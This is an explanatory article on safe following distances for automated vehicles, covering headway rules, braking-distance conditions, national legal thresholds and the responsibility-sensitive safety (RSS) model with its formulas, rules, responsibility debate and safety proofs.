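# Safe-distance models for automated vehicles: time headway, responsibility-sensitive safety and the ISO 34502 test framework

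## What does a safe following distance assert?

A safe-distance model is a rule for how much room a vehicle must keep so that it can avoid a collision, given stated assumptions about how quickly it reacts and how hard it and nearby vehicles can brake. Courts and road-safety bodies have used rough versions for decades, such as the advice to stay two seconds behind the car ahead. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a driverless taxi, is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a supervising human while engaged. It requires a more exact model because developers must give the computer a definite distance to keep, and testers need one to test against.

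The simplest models set a fixed time gap to the vehicle ahead. Braking-distance models calculate the gap from speeds, reaction time and braking rates. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, builds a set of driving rules on that calculation. Regulators also use reference driver models, which simulate a driver with a fixed delay and fixed braking to determine whether a given collision was avoidable. ISO 34502, an international standard often mentioned alongside these models, is a process for deriving test scenarios and judging the results. Its publicly readable text contains no distance formula.

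The plainest case for all the distance models is one car following another in a single lane, and the basic terms come from there.

### Time headway and time to collision

The subject vehicle, which some papers call the ego vehicle, is the one under test or control. The other vehicle is the one whose behaviour challenges it, in this case the vehicle in front. The gap is the distance from the subject vehicle's front bumper to the other vehicle's rear bumper. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses this convention to compare 33 safety metrics from 1967 to 2022.

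Time headway is the gap divided by the follower's speed, and it doesn't depend on the leader's speed. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 27.8 m every second, so if it is 50 m behind the next car, its headway is 1.8 seconds. That is how long its front bumper needs to reach the spot where the leader's rear bumper is now.

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap between two cars divided by their closing speed. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 50 m behind one travelling at 20 m/s, closes at 10 m/s and has a TTC of 5 seconds. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, the gap stays constant and TTC is undefined, even if they are three metres apart.

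Time headway and time to collision (TTC) are both expressed in seconds, but Singh and colleagues put them in different classes. Headway is calculated directly from an observer's measurements and is correct without any assumption about what happens next. TTC is a prediction that holds only if both vehicles keep their present speed and heading. Under that assumption, the collision at the stated time can be proved. Neither measure includes braking ability, which is needed to determine whether a gap is large enough to stop in.

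### The stopping condition

Suppose the front vehicle brakes to a stop without warning. Let v_r and b_r be the speed and braking rate of the rear vehicle, v_f and b_f those of the front vehicle, t the rear vehicle's reaction time, and d the gap when the front vehicle starts to brake.

1. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v needs v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed on the way down is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b).
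2. The leader therefore comes to rest v_f²/(2b_f) beyond the point where it began to brake.
3. The follower carries on at v_r for the reaction time, which takes it v_r·t, and then needs another v_r²/(2b_r) to stop.
4. With both at rest, the gap that remains is d + v_f²/(2b_f) − v_r·t − v_r²/(2b_r). The follower has stopped short of the leader if that number is not negative.

Rearranging step 4 gives the stopping condition:

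d ≥ v_r·t + v_r²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

If two cars are travelling at 100 km/h and both can brake at 8 m/s², each needs 48.2 m to stop once it starts braking. Because these distances are equal, a follower with a one-second reaction time needs a gap of only 27.8 m, the distance it travels before braking. If the follower can brake at only 6 m/s², the required gap rises to 43.9 m.

Headway rules come from the first of those two results. With equal speeds and equal braking, the stopping condition reduces to d ≥ v_r·t, so any headway longer than the reaction time is enough. *Headway times and road safety* (2012), from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, bases the usual two-second advice on drivers' reaction times under various circumstances and describes two seconds as sufficient for most drivers, mainly on motorways. The rule can fail badly when the speeds differ. A car doing 30 m/s that comes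 upon a stationary queue 80 m ahead has a headway of 2.7 seconds, which satisfies the two-second rule, but it needs 86 m to stop with a one-second reaction time and 8 m/s² of braking.

A headway rule sets the gap from the follower's speed alone. Under a braking model, there is no collision if the leader brakes no harder than b_f and the follower reacts within t and then brakes at b_r or more. If any of these conditions fails, the model no longer rules out a collision. For example, a leader that runs into a stationary lorry stops within a few metres, far more sharply than brakes allow. A gap below the threshold means only that a crash could follow if the leader braked at its limit now.

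Since the leader could do that at any time, the follower has to meet the condition continuously. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (2025) builds a driving model on this idea. The simulated follower plans at every instant for the leader to brake to a complete stop, because the leader's future behaviour is unpredictable. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026), on convoys of automated vehicles, calculates the final gap as in step 4, by subtracting the difference in braking distances from the initial gap. It adds that the resulting set of safe states is not a cautious approximation, because the leader may start braking at any point and a follower outside the set is already exposed to a collision.

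### When the follower brakes harder

Step 4 is weak because it compares only the vehicles' final positions and assumes without proof that the follower stayed behind the leader throughout.

Suppose the follower is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², the leader is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², and the reaction time is zero. The follower stops in 56.25 m and the leader in 50 m, so the stopping condition gives a required gap of 6.25 m. But the follower is initially closing at 10 m/s, and because it brakes harder, its closing speed falls by 4 m/s every second. The speeds match after 2.5 seconds, when both cars are travelling at 10 m/s. By then the gap has shrunk by 10 × 2.5 − ½ × 4 × 2.5² = 12.5 m, so the required gap is actually twice what the stopping condition gives.

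A driver who relied on the 6.25 m gap would hit the leader after about 0.7 seconds, still closing at about 7 m/s. A driver who starts 12.5 m behind just avoids contact. The gap then widens to 6.25 m because the follower stops first while the leader rolls on.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) reports a problem with the RSS following-distance formula, which adds to the stopping condition an allowance for a follower that is still accelerating during its reaction time. A derivation from stopping distances had confirmed the formula, but simulation then revealed cases where the two cars overlapped partway through the manoeuvre and still stopped in the right order. The paper's example is a follower that has matched speeds with a leader whose brakes are much worse. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader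 at 4 m/s², and the follower holds its speed for a one-second reaction time. The stopping formula gives a minimum gap of −26 m, which would allow the cars to start out touching. The follower actually needs a gap of 4 m, because it closes 2 m during its reaction time and another 2 m before it slows to the leader's speed.

The repair is to calculate the gap at the moment of equal speeds as well. When the reaction time is over, the follower is faster than the leader by w = v_r − v_f + b_f·t. The requirement for this case is then

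d ≥ (v_r − v_f)·t + ½·b_f·t² + w²/(2(b_r − b_f))

When t = 0, only the last term remains, and it gives the 12.5 m in the example. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a program that generates difficult traffic scenarios for simulators, uses this no-delay version. It takes the larger of the stopping-point difference and (v_r − v_f)²/(2(b_r − b_f)) as the gap below which braking alone cannot prevent a crash.

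The extra term describes a moment that may never occur. It applies only when the follower brakes harder, is still faster than the leader after its reaction time, and stops before the leader does. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* uses the same conditions to separate its cases. If the follower stops after the leader, the gap is smallest once both cars have stopped, and the ordinary stopping condition is correct. Using the extra term in that case can greatly overstate the distance needed. For a follower at 30 m/s braking at 8.1 m/s² behind a leader at 20 m/s braking at 8 m/s², it gives 500 m, when the cars need 31 m.

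### Rules of thumb and legal thresholds

German traffic law obliges a driver to keep, as a rule, enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly, and forbids the driver in front to brake hard without a compelling reason. This has the same conditional form as the stopping condition, places a duty on each driver and gives no numbers. Hessisches Ministerium für Wirtschaft's *Bußgeldkatalog* (2025), a guide to traffic fines from the state of Hesse, gives a rule of thumb called "half the speedometer", under which the distance in metres is half the speed in km/h, so 30 m at 60 km/h and 50 m at 100 km/h. Because the gap is proportional to speed, the rule amounts to a constant time headway of 1.8 seconds.

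Fines start at much shorter distances. Above 80 km/h, a German driver pays 75 euros and gets a penalty point for keeping less than half of the half-speedometer distance, which at 100 km/h means less than 25 m, or 0.9 seconds. Above 100 km/h, the driver also loses their licence for a month if the gap is less than three tenths of the half-speedometer distance. The courts use a different threshold for a dangerous gap, though people often assume it is the same 0.9 seconds. According to Haufe's *Sicherheitsabstand*, a legal reference work, the gap on a fast road must not fall below 1.5 seconds, and an "endangering" distance begins under 0.8 seconds, a figure from a Cologne appeal court in 1992.

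Other countries use other values. Criticality Metrics' *Time Headway (THW)*, an entry in an online catalogue of safety measures, lists a recommended 3 seconds in Sweden, with fines below 1 second, and a recommended 2 seconds in Austria, with fines below 0.4 seconds. Austrian judges regard a much longer gap than 0.4 seconds as the minimum. In the case of a driver who had left 4 m, the administrative tribunal UVS Vorarlberg (2007) put the minimum at roughly the distance covered in one second of reaction, about 30 m at 100 km/h. A Swiss judgment on entscheidsuche.ch (2010) accepts both half the speedometer reading in metres and two seconds as rules for cars on a dry road, and treats 0.6 seconds or less as a heightened danger in itself.

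We can use the stopping condition to compare these rules by how hard the follower must brake. In the table, both cars start at 100 km/h, the follower reacts in one second and the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The last column gives the weakest braking that still stops the follower in time.

| Rule | Headway | Gap at 100 km/h | Braking the follower needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish recommendation | 3 s | 83.3 m | 3.7 m/s² |
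| Two-second rule | 2 s | 55.6 m | 5.1 m/s² |
| Half the speedometer | 1.8 s | 50 m | 5.5 m/s² |
| German threshold for fines | 0.9 s | 25 m | 8.5 m/s² |

Only the first three rows leave room for a follower with clearly worse brakes than the leader's. A driver at the threshold for a German fine has to brake harder than the car in front, and Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake above 1 g (9.8 m/s²). A quicker reaction would help. *Praxishilfen zur Verkehrssicherheit Abstand*, from the German Road Safety Council (DVR), gives a reaction time of about 0.8 seconds for a person paying close attention. The Cologne court's figure is also 0.8 seconds, which makes physical sense as a limit because an alert driver following any closer would hit the braking car in front even with equally good brakes.

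### How closely people follow

Many drivers keep a shorter distance than any of the recommendations. The German insurers' accident research unit (UDV), with the Technical University of Dresden, filmed motorway traffic from drones and published the results as *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024). The open-road part covered 20 sites, ten accident black spots and ten control points, with three hours of video at each. The unit counted any gap under two seconds as critical, since the "half the speedometer" rule gives 1.8 seconds.

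In the left-hand, faster lane of two-lane carriageways, 28 percent of gaps were under one second and another 32 to 36 percent were between one and two seconds. In the right-hand lane, 23 percent were under two seconds. Speed alone doesn't explain the difference between lanes. On three-lane sections, short gaps were most common between 100 and 140 km/h, where 35 to 49 percent were under two seconds. Above 160 km/h the share fell to 19 percent, presumably because people only drive that fast on fairly empty roads. At most four percent of trucks came within one second of the vehicle in front.

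These percentages include vehicles with four seconds or more of clear road ahead, so the share of short gaps must be higher among drivers who are following another vehicle. An automated car that kept a two-second gap in that left-hand lane would leave more room than six in ten of the vehicles around it.

It is harder to tell whether the short gaps cause the crashes. German statistics for 2022 attribute 6,971 of 23,190 recorded driving errors in motorway accidents to insufficient distance, about 30 percent, up from 20 percent in 2010. But somebody assigns that label after a rear-end collision, when the gap has already proved too short. In the drone data, short gaps were less common at the black spots in the left-hand lane of the three-lane sections, where 43 percent were under two seconds, compared with 52 percent at the control points. Across all the measured sections, however, UDV found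 a larger share of short gaps as traffic approached the road's capacity. Accidents also cluster at high volumes, and jams and sudden slowing ahead are common circumstances in the accident descriptions. This fits the conditional, since a short gap does no harm until the leader brakes hard, which tends to happen in dense traffic.

### Judging a vehicle and limiting a controller

Engineers use distance models in two ways. Singh and colleagues distinguish evaluation after the fact, where a data set "is presented as it stands", from checking at run time, where the result feeds into the vehicle's planning and control. Some measures serve both purposes, and the same inequality can be used for either. Their list of metrics also includes UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping.

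A test at the University of Michigan shows the first use. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in 14 kinds of simulated traffic situation. They graded each cut-in case by the smallest deceleration that would avoid a collision, which is the stopping calculation run backwards from a known gap, as in the table above. They then compared that figure with how hard human drivers brake in recorded cut-ins, and dropped the cases that required harder braking than humans had managed. They ran each case three times and counted a collision in any run as a failure. Autoware passed all 36 cut-in cases and all 40 car-following cases. It was in the most cautious of the five behaviour categories every time it cruised or slowed behind a leader. Because only collisions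 counted as failures, the test gave no reason to drive less cautiously.

Anyone who judges safety by distance instead of collisions has to decide whose fault a short gap is. German courts have long faced this problem with human drivers. A driver commits no offence if the gap was too short only briefly because the vehicle ahead braked suddenly or changed lanes, but the courts disagree about what counts as brief. According to Haufe, the appeal court in Hamm required the gap to be too short for at least three seconds or 140 m of travel, while those in Koblenz and Oldenburg have accepted a brief shortfall as enough for a fine.

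For the second use, the check has to happen before the car moves. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses a large language model to propose driving actions, ranked from best to worst. A filter translates each action into a logical formula, combines it with traffic rules written in the same form, and computes which positions and speeds the car could reach while satisfying both and avoiding collisions. The car carries out the highest-ranked action for which such states exist. If no action qualifies, or if the language model doesn't answer in time, the car follows a reserve fail-safe trajectory. Lin and colleagues stress that the strength of the guarantee depends on how accurately the system predicts other traffic. Unlike a tester, who can measure the leader's braking rate from a recording, the controller must assume a value of b_f before the leader brakes.

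## How does responsibility-sensitive safety turn a distance into a driving rule?

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) sets by convention how hard a controller should expect the vehicle in front to brake. Every driver may assume that others will stay within certain limits, and a driver who breaks those limits is responsible for any resulting crash. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) define a safe distance, a duty to act once that distance is gone, and a test of who is responsible if the vehicles then collide. All three worked for Mobileye, which sells driving systems and stood to gain from a safety model that regulators accept. By 2019, according to Koopman and colleagues, RSS was running in the automated test fleet of Mobileye and its parent company, Intel.

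### Why RSS does not assume the worst

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. No action meets that definition for a car surrounded by other vehicles in the middle lane of a busy motorway, because it has nowhere to go if one of them steers into it. A manufacturer could keep its cars out of middle lanes, but Weast (2020) points out in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that nobody would want to ride in them. Weast, who worked at Intel, applies the same reasoning to following distance. A car that had to guarantee it would never hit the vehicle in front, anywhere in the world, would have to assume that every vehicle could brake like a racing car, and would leave so much room that it held up traffic.

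RSS draws on tort law, the law of compensation for harm, where a "duty of care" obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. RSS defines "reasonable" with numbers. A car must allow for the hardest braking, the quickest swerve and the slowest reaction that one can fairly expect of other drivers, and may ignore anything beyond that. Regulators would have to set the numbers, which is a problem in itself. RSS is meant to match human judgement about who is at fault, let a car drive briskly enough to be useful, and be simple enough that a developer can prove a car obeys it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates RSS into a logic of duties and permissions, and reads it as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively.

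"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" gives a second reason for using a model, which is that road testing can't confirm the safety level it aims for. The paper puts the human rate at one death per million hours of driving and argues that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Checking that would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Even a clean record would be weak evidence, because a car that fails once per billion hours on average still has about a 37 percent chance of driving a billion hours without a failure.

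### The distance behind another car

The RSS distance for two vehicles going the same way is the stopping condition with one more assumption. It keeps the speeds v_r and v_f and the braking rates b_r and b_f, and adds a, the highest acceleration the rear vehicle might reach before it responds. With ρ (rho) for the response time,

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

with zero in place of any negative result.

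- The first two terms, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ², are the distance the rear vehicle covers before it starts to brake.
- The term (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_r) is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The rate b_r is the least braking it must apply. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction for logicians and software scientists, reads it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable.
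- The last term, v_f²/(2b_f), is the distance the front vehicle needs to stop if it brakes as hard as anyone can reasonably expect.

The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear vehicle accelerates fully during the response time, because that vehicle may be speeding up when the leader brakes and RSS does not restrict what it does in that period. The formula also requires b_r to be smaller than b_f, because comparing stopping distances alone can be misleading when the follower has the better brakes.

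Suppose both cars are travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), the response time is 0.6 seconds, the acceleration is 5 m/s², the follower brakes at 6 m/s² and the leader at 8 m/s².

1. During the response time the follower covers 16.7 + 0.9 = 17.6 m.
2. It is then travelling at 30.8 m/s, or 111 km/h, and needs 78.9 m to stop.
3. The leader stops in 48.2 m.
4. The RSS distance is 17.6 + 78.9 − 48.2 = 48.3 m, a headway of about 1.7 seconds.

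Without the acceleration, the same cars would need only 32.7 m. The acceleration adds only 0.9 m to the distance covered during the response time, so nearly all of the difference comes from braking from 111 km/h instead of 100 km/h.

The result at 100 km/h is close to the German "half the speedometer" rule. The two differ more at other speeds because the RSS headway grows with speed.

| Speed of both cars | RSS distance | Headway | Half the speedometer |
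|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 20.9 m | 1.5 s | 25 m |
| 100 km/h | 48.3 m | 1.7 s | 50 m |
| 130 km/h | 68.5 m | 1.9 s | 65 m |

Unlike a headway rule, the formula also responds to the leader's speed. If the leader is doing 80 km/h and the follower 100, the distance rises to 65.6 m. Behind a stationary car it is 96.5 m. The follower would need the same 96.5 m at any leader speed if it assumed that the leader could stop instantly. Assuming instead that the leader brakes at no more than b_f = 8 m/s² halves that distance when both cars are doing 100 km/h.

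### Oncoming cars and sideways room

A driver who hits the car in front is not always at fault. The authors give the case of a car that stops, then suddenly reverses towards a parking space and into the path of the car behind. For vehicles moving towards each other they therefore use a separate distance, in which both brake. Let v₁ be the speed of the car in its proper lane and v₂ that of the car on the wrong side, with braking rates b₁ and b₂:

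d_min = v₁·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v₁ + a·ρ)²/(2b₁) + v₂·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v₂ + a·ρ)²/(2b₂)

Here the safe distance is the sum of the two cars' stopping distances, whereas in the same-direction case the leader's stopping distance is subtracted from the follower's. The car on the wrong side has to brake harder than the one in its proper lane, so b₂ is larger than b₁. For two cars meeting at 80 km/h each, with b₁ = 4 m/s², b₂ = 6 m/s² and the other values as before, the distance is 161 m.

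Sideways distance follows the same pattern. Both cars might drift towards each other during the response time, at up to a small sideways acceleration a_lat, and then steer back at a rate of at least b_lat until neither is moving sideways. If s₁ and s₂ are their speeds towards each other at the start, the lateral distance is

d_min = μ + s₁·ρ + ½·a_lat·ρ² + (s₁ + a_lat·ρ)²/(2b_lat) + s₂·ρ + ½·a_lat·ρ² + (s₂ + a_lat·ρ)²/(2b_lat)

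RSS includes the margin μ (mu) because no car holds a perfectly straight line, and also uses it to define sideways speed. If a car drifts off its line and returns before leaving a band of width μ, RSS treats its sideways speed as zero. Otherwise, its sideways speed is its average sideways speed up to the point where it leaves the band. With μ at 10 cm, a_lat at 0.2 m/s² and b_lat at 0.8 m/s², two cars driving straight need 19 cm between them. If one drifts towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 72 cm.

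### Dangerous situations and the proper response

Two cars can collide only if they are close both along the road and across it. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are far inside each other's following distance, but they will not collide as long as neither moves over. Cars in the same lane have no sideways room, but they are safe as long as the gap between them is long enough. RSS therefore counts a situation as dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too short. The moment this becomes true is the danger threshold, which earlier versions of the paper called the "blame time".

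The proper response is the set of limits the cars must follow next. It depends on which distance became unsafe last, because that distance had been keeping the cars apart.

If the cars were following one another and the gap became too short, the limits apply along the road. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that it must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car may do anything except brake harder than b_f. Mobileye's web page *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* describes the same behaviour, with the car braking until it has restored the distance or come to a standstill. If the cars were approaching head-on, both must brake.

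If the cars were already side by side when the sideways distance became too short, the limits apply to their sideways motion. After the response time, a car moving towards its neighbour must brake sideways at b_lat or harder until it stops drifting, and may not drift that way again while the danger lasts.

A car usually has several neighbours, and responsibility-sensitive safety applies to each pair of cars separately. Each pair produces limits on the car's acceleration along and across the lane, and the car obeys the strictest. These limits can't contradict each other because each requires the car to brake relative to the road. If they instead required it to move away from the other vehicle, a car between two others might have to go both ways at once. There is a proof that no two cars collide if every car obeys the limits at all times.

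The limits leave a car considerable freedom. It may pull into a 50 m gap at 100 km/h, even if the driver behind would prefer more room, and may keep accelerating up to the threshold. *Algorithmic Ethics* describes this as permission to drive assertively.

### The five rules

Mobileye and Intel present RSS to the public as five rules, which both Weast and Hasuo list:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
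2. Leave other drivers enough room when you change lanes.
3. "Right of way is given, not taken."
4. Take extra care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

The distance formulas cover the rules on following and cutting in. The other three need further definitions.

**Right of way.** At a junction, longitudinal and lateral motion are no longer clearly distinct. A car approaching on a side road is moving sideways very fast relative to the main road, so a driver on the main road who applied the lateral formula would slow down for every such car. Responsibility-sensitive safety therefore treats each route separately and gives one of them priority. Two cars on crossing routes are at a safe distance if any of the following holds.

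- The car without priority can still stop before it enters the other route. With the values from the example, a car approaching a give-way line at 30 km/h must be at least 16.6 m away. If it gets too close, it has to brake, and the car with priority drives on as normal.
- One car is ahead of the other at the crossing, and the car behind can stop in time even if the one ahead brakes at b_f. In this case the car behind has to brake, whether or not it has priority.
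- The cars can't reach the point where their paths cross at the same time. If that stops being true, both must brake.

The third rule gets its meaning from the middle condition. For example, a car may be approaching a green light at 50 km/h while a vehicle that ran the red is stuck in the junction. If the car is more than 33 m away, it must stop, and it is responsible if it hits the other vehicle.

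**Limited visibility.** A car has to behave as if another road user might be in any spot it can't see, moving at any reasonable speed. For hidden vehicles, RSS sets upper limits on that speed, which depend on the road and on who has priority. Without these limits, a car waiting to pull out past a building would have to allow for another one approaching at any speed, and would never move.

Pedestrians hidden from view are harder to plan for. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which applies RSS to a list of common crash types from the US road safety agency, gives the example of a child who chases a ball out from between parked cars at 10 km/h. The camera might not see the child until 0.3 m of road remained, so a car planning for the worst case would have to pass at less than 1 m/s. Mobileye puts the distance the child needs to stop at about 15 m, although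 its stated values (half a second's delay, acceleration and braking of 2 m/s²) give only about 5 m. Either distance is most of the width of a residential street. Because drivers don't normally pass parked cars at walking pace, Mobileye relaxes the rule. The car is not responsible for hitting a hidden pedestrian if it had not been speeding, did not accelerate after the pedestrian came into view, braked until the impact, and was slower on average than the pedestrian.

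Another vehicle can also hide an obstacle. Suppose a car follows another at the proper distance, and the leader swerves at the last moment to reveal a stationary vehicle. To be safe against that, a car braking at 10 m/s² from 30 m/s would need 45 m of clear road even if it reacted instantly, which the paper treats as too much for ordinary motorway driving. The paper instead lets the follower assume that the leader is keeping a proper distance from whatever is ahead. If the follower then hits the stationary vehicle, the paper concedes that there may be no clear responsibility, because the follower made a permitted assumption and the leader, who behaved badly, was not in the crash.

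**Evasive manoeuvres.** The last rule applies when another driver has not made the proper response. The car then assumes that the other vehicle will keep accelerating or braking as it is now. If a manoeuvre exists that avoids the collision, ends outside the dangerous situation, and keeps to the car's limits with respect to everyone else, the car must make it. The car may not, for instance, brake harder than b_f, because the driver behind is relying on that limit.

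The evasive rule closes a gap left by the cautious braking values. With the example's numbers, the RSS stopping distance at 50 km/h is 33 m, but a car that held its speed for 0.6 seconds and then braked at 8 m/s² would stop in 20.4 m. If a pedestrian crosses against the light 25 m ahead, the car would not be at fault for hitting them under the distance rule alone. The evasive rule requires it to brake hard and stop.

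Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, writes that a car may break traffic law to escape a collision, such as by crossing a solid line. It must not choose a milder crash over a worse one, because it can't judge severity reliably. He gives the example of a baby in the back seat of the car that looked like the better one to hit.

### Who is responsible after a crash

Any crash between two cars must come after a danger threshold. To assign responsibility, an investigator checks whether each car kept to its proper response from that threshold until the impact. Any car that broke its limits during that period is responsible, so both cars can be responsible for the same crash.

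In one example of a reckless cut-in, the subject vehicle and another car are both travelling at 100 km/h in neighbouring lanes, with the other car 20 m ahead. That gap is well short of the 48.3 m that RSS requires, but there is no danger yet because the sideways distance is safe. The other car then moves across until the sideways distance is also too short, which is the danger threshold. Because the sideways distance became unsafe last, the proper response is sideways too, and the other car has to stop moving over. The subject vehicle is driving straight, so it has no sideways motion to correct.

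If the other car continues into the lane and then brakes sharply, it is responsible for the crash, even though the subject vehicle hit it from behind. Straightening up in the new lane doesn't remove that responsibility, because the other car broke its limits after the threshold and the gap has been too short ever since. Under the evasive rule, the subject vehicle must still drop back until the gap is safe, if it can do so without endangering anyone else. If it doesn't try, it shares the responsibility.

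If the other car instead cuts in 60 m ahead, the gap is long enough and the cut-in creates no danger. If that car later brakes at 8 m/s² or less and the subject vehicle hits it, the subject vehicle is responsible, as it would be with any other car it was following.

German courts treat cut-ins in much the same way, excusing a driver whose gap was briefly too short because another car had changed lanes. The courts disagree about what counts as "brief", and RSS replaces that judgment with a calculation that depends on the chosen braking rates. Hasuo lists attributing liability among the first uses people pursued for RSS. He sees a commercial benefit in it, since a clear boundary would spare manufacturers the risk of unexpected claims.

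### When blame and careful driving come apart

RSS assigns responsibility for a crash based on recorded speeds and distances, and a court may judge the same crash differently. Under RSS, the car in front may brake at any rate up to b_f without the compelling reason that German law requires, and a driver who was following too closely is solely responsible for hitting it. Weast accepts this consequence for automated cars that brake because of a false alarm. He writes that such braking makes the ride uncomfortable but causes no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Many drivers on German motorways don't keep that distance.

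Conversely, *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS can hold a vehicle responsible when it departs from the proper response in a way that helps other road users. Under the example's limits, one such case would be a driver who brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid hitting a child and is hit from behind by a car following at exactly the minimum gap.

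The safety researcher Phil Koopman goes further and argues that blame is the wrong measure. *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* discusses crash statistics for driverless taxis rather than RSS, but its argument also applies to RSS. Koopman imagines a robotaxi that brakes so unexpectedly that human drivers keep running into it. It is never at fault, but it crashes twice as often as a human driver, and the car's lack of fault does not make its passengers safer. *The AV Blame Game* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about a car whose makers could prove in court that others caused every crash. Koopman adds that the rules for dividing fault vary between US states, and that counting only at-fault crashes gives a car no credit for avoiding crashes that other people's mistakes would have caused.

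Shashua had already answered part of this in 2017. He calls it a misunderstanding that RSS exists to protect manufacturers from liability, and writes that human judgement "includes avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame". His example is the blocked junction, where a car with a green light would be at fault for driving on. The evasive rule supports him, since under RSS a car is responsible for a crash it could have escaped but didn't try to. The rule doesn't cover Koopman's robotaxi, which provokes crashes while staying within its limits and has no way out once the car behind is too close. RSS also requires little anticipation. Except where visibility is limited, a car has no duty to act before the danger threshold, although a careful driver might already have moved away from a weaving lorry. Shashua's forecast of a thousandfold improvement covers only collisions that automated cars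 cause, not those they are merely involved in.

He also challenged critics to find an accident where RSS assigns blame in a way that common sense would reject. Mobileye had found none, he wrote, in 37 crash types that cover 99.4 percent of crashes in the US agency's study. But the company's analysis of those crash types, which leaves out vehicle failures and collisions with stationary objects, includes a possible example. When a car pulls out in front of one with priority and leaves it enough room to stop, RSS can hold the car with priority solely responsible for a collision. Mobileye admits that people would often put some of the blame on the car that pulled out. It replies that RSS errs on the side of caution, because an automated car with priority will never insist on it. This reply doesn't cover the case where the automated car pulls out and the human driver fails to brake. RSS then clears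 the automated car of a crash for which, by Mobileye's own account, many people would partly blame it.

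## What has been proved about these rules, and on what assumptions?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that no two cars collide if every car keeps to its proper response. They show that the cars start in a safe state, and that every step the rules allow leads back to a safe state without a crash. The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane, where neither ever reverses.

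1. The follower sets off only when the gap is safe, because the proper response forbids a stationary car to start moving in a dangerous situation.
2. While the gap is safe there is no collision, since a gap has to become too short before it can close.
3. If the gap does become too short, it was still safe a moment earlier. The follower therefore has just enough room to use up its response time and brake to a stop, provided the leader brakes no harder than b_f.
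4. The follower brakes until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. In the first case the argument returns to step 2, and in the second to step 1.

All this proof requires of the leader is that it doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f, so the guarantee holds for an automated car even if the driver ahead doesn't know the RSS rules. The guarantee is weaker for cars that meet head-on or drift towards each other, because the safe distance is then calculated on the assumption that both will brake. If one doesn't, the evasive rule applies, but it helps only when there is a way to avoid the collision.

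### From two cars to a whole road

Every collision is between two vehicles, so applying the same induction to each pair covers any number of cars. This works only if a car with several neighbours can obey all its limits at once. In a queue of three, with the example values from the previous section, the middle car must brake at 6 m/s² or more because of the car in front and at no more than 8 m/s² because of the car behind, so it can obey both limits. If the rules also told a leader to speed up when a car approached fast from behind, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would have to consider all the cars together, which takes more computation and a different kind of proof.

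The RSS theorem for many cars covers roads where all lanes share the same geometry. Where differently shaped routes overlap, as at a merge, the limits on a car's movement can conflict. For example, a car may have one neighbour on a straight route and another on a route that bends away from it. To avoid drifting towards the first neighbour, the car must drive straight, but to avoid drifting towards the second, it must follow the centre of the bending route. This is one reason RSS has separate, priority-based definitions for junctions.

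### A rule as a condition and a response

Hasuo describes an RSS rule as a pair. The first part is a condition that a car can check at once from present positions and speeds, such as a gap longer than the RSS distance. The second is a proper response, a way of driving that typically ends with the car at a standstill. Each rule belongs to one kind of traffic situation and needs two proofs:

- **Safety.** If the condition holds and the car begins the response, no collision follows.
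- **Responsibility.** A car that begins the response while the condition holds keeps to the five RSS rules throughout.

The safety proof for one car assumes that the other cars drive responsibly. The responsibility proof shows that this car also drives responsibly, so the safety proofs for the other cars can assume it does.

For the single lane, Hasuo's safety proof starts from the worst case that the RSS formula assumes. Because b_r is smaller than b_f, the follower always loses speed more slowly than the leader while both are moving. Once the follower is the faster car, it therefore stays faster until it stops. That leaves these patterns:

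- The follower is faster from the start. The gap shrinks all the way and is smallest when the follower stops.
- The follower is slower at first and faster later. With the example values, a car at 80 km/h behind one at 100 km/h becomes the faster after 0.43 seconds. The gap widens, then shrinks, and is smallest either at the start or when the follower stops.
- The follower is slower until it stops. A car at 50 km/h behind one at 100 km/h comes to rest just before the leader does, so the gap is smallest at the start.

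In every pattern, the gap is smallest at the start or the end, and the distance given by the RSS formula is enough to keep the cars apart at both moments. If the follower had better brakes than the car ahead, the gap could be smallest midway, as in the simulated overlaps that Koopman and colleagues reported.

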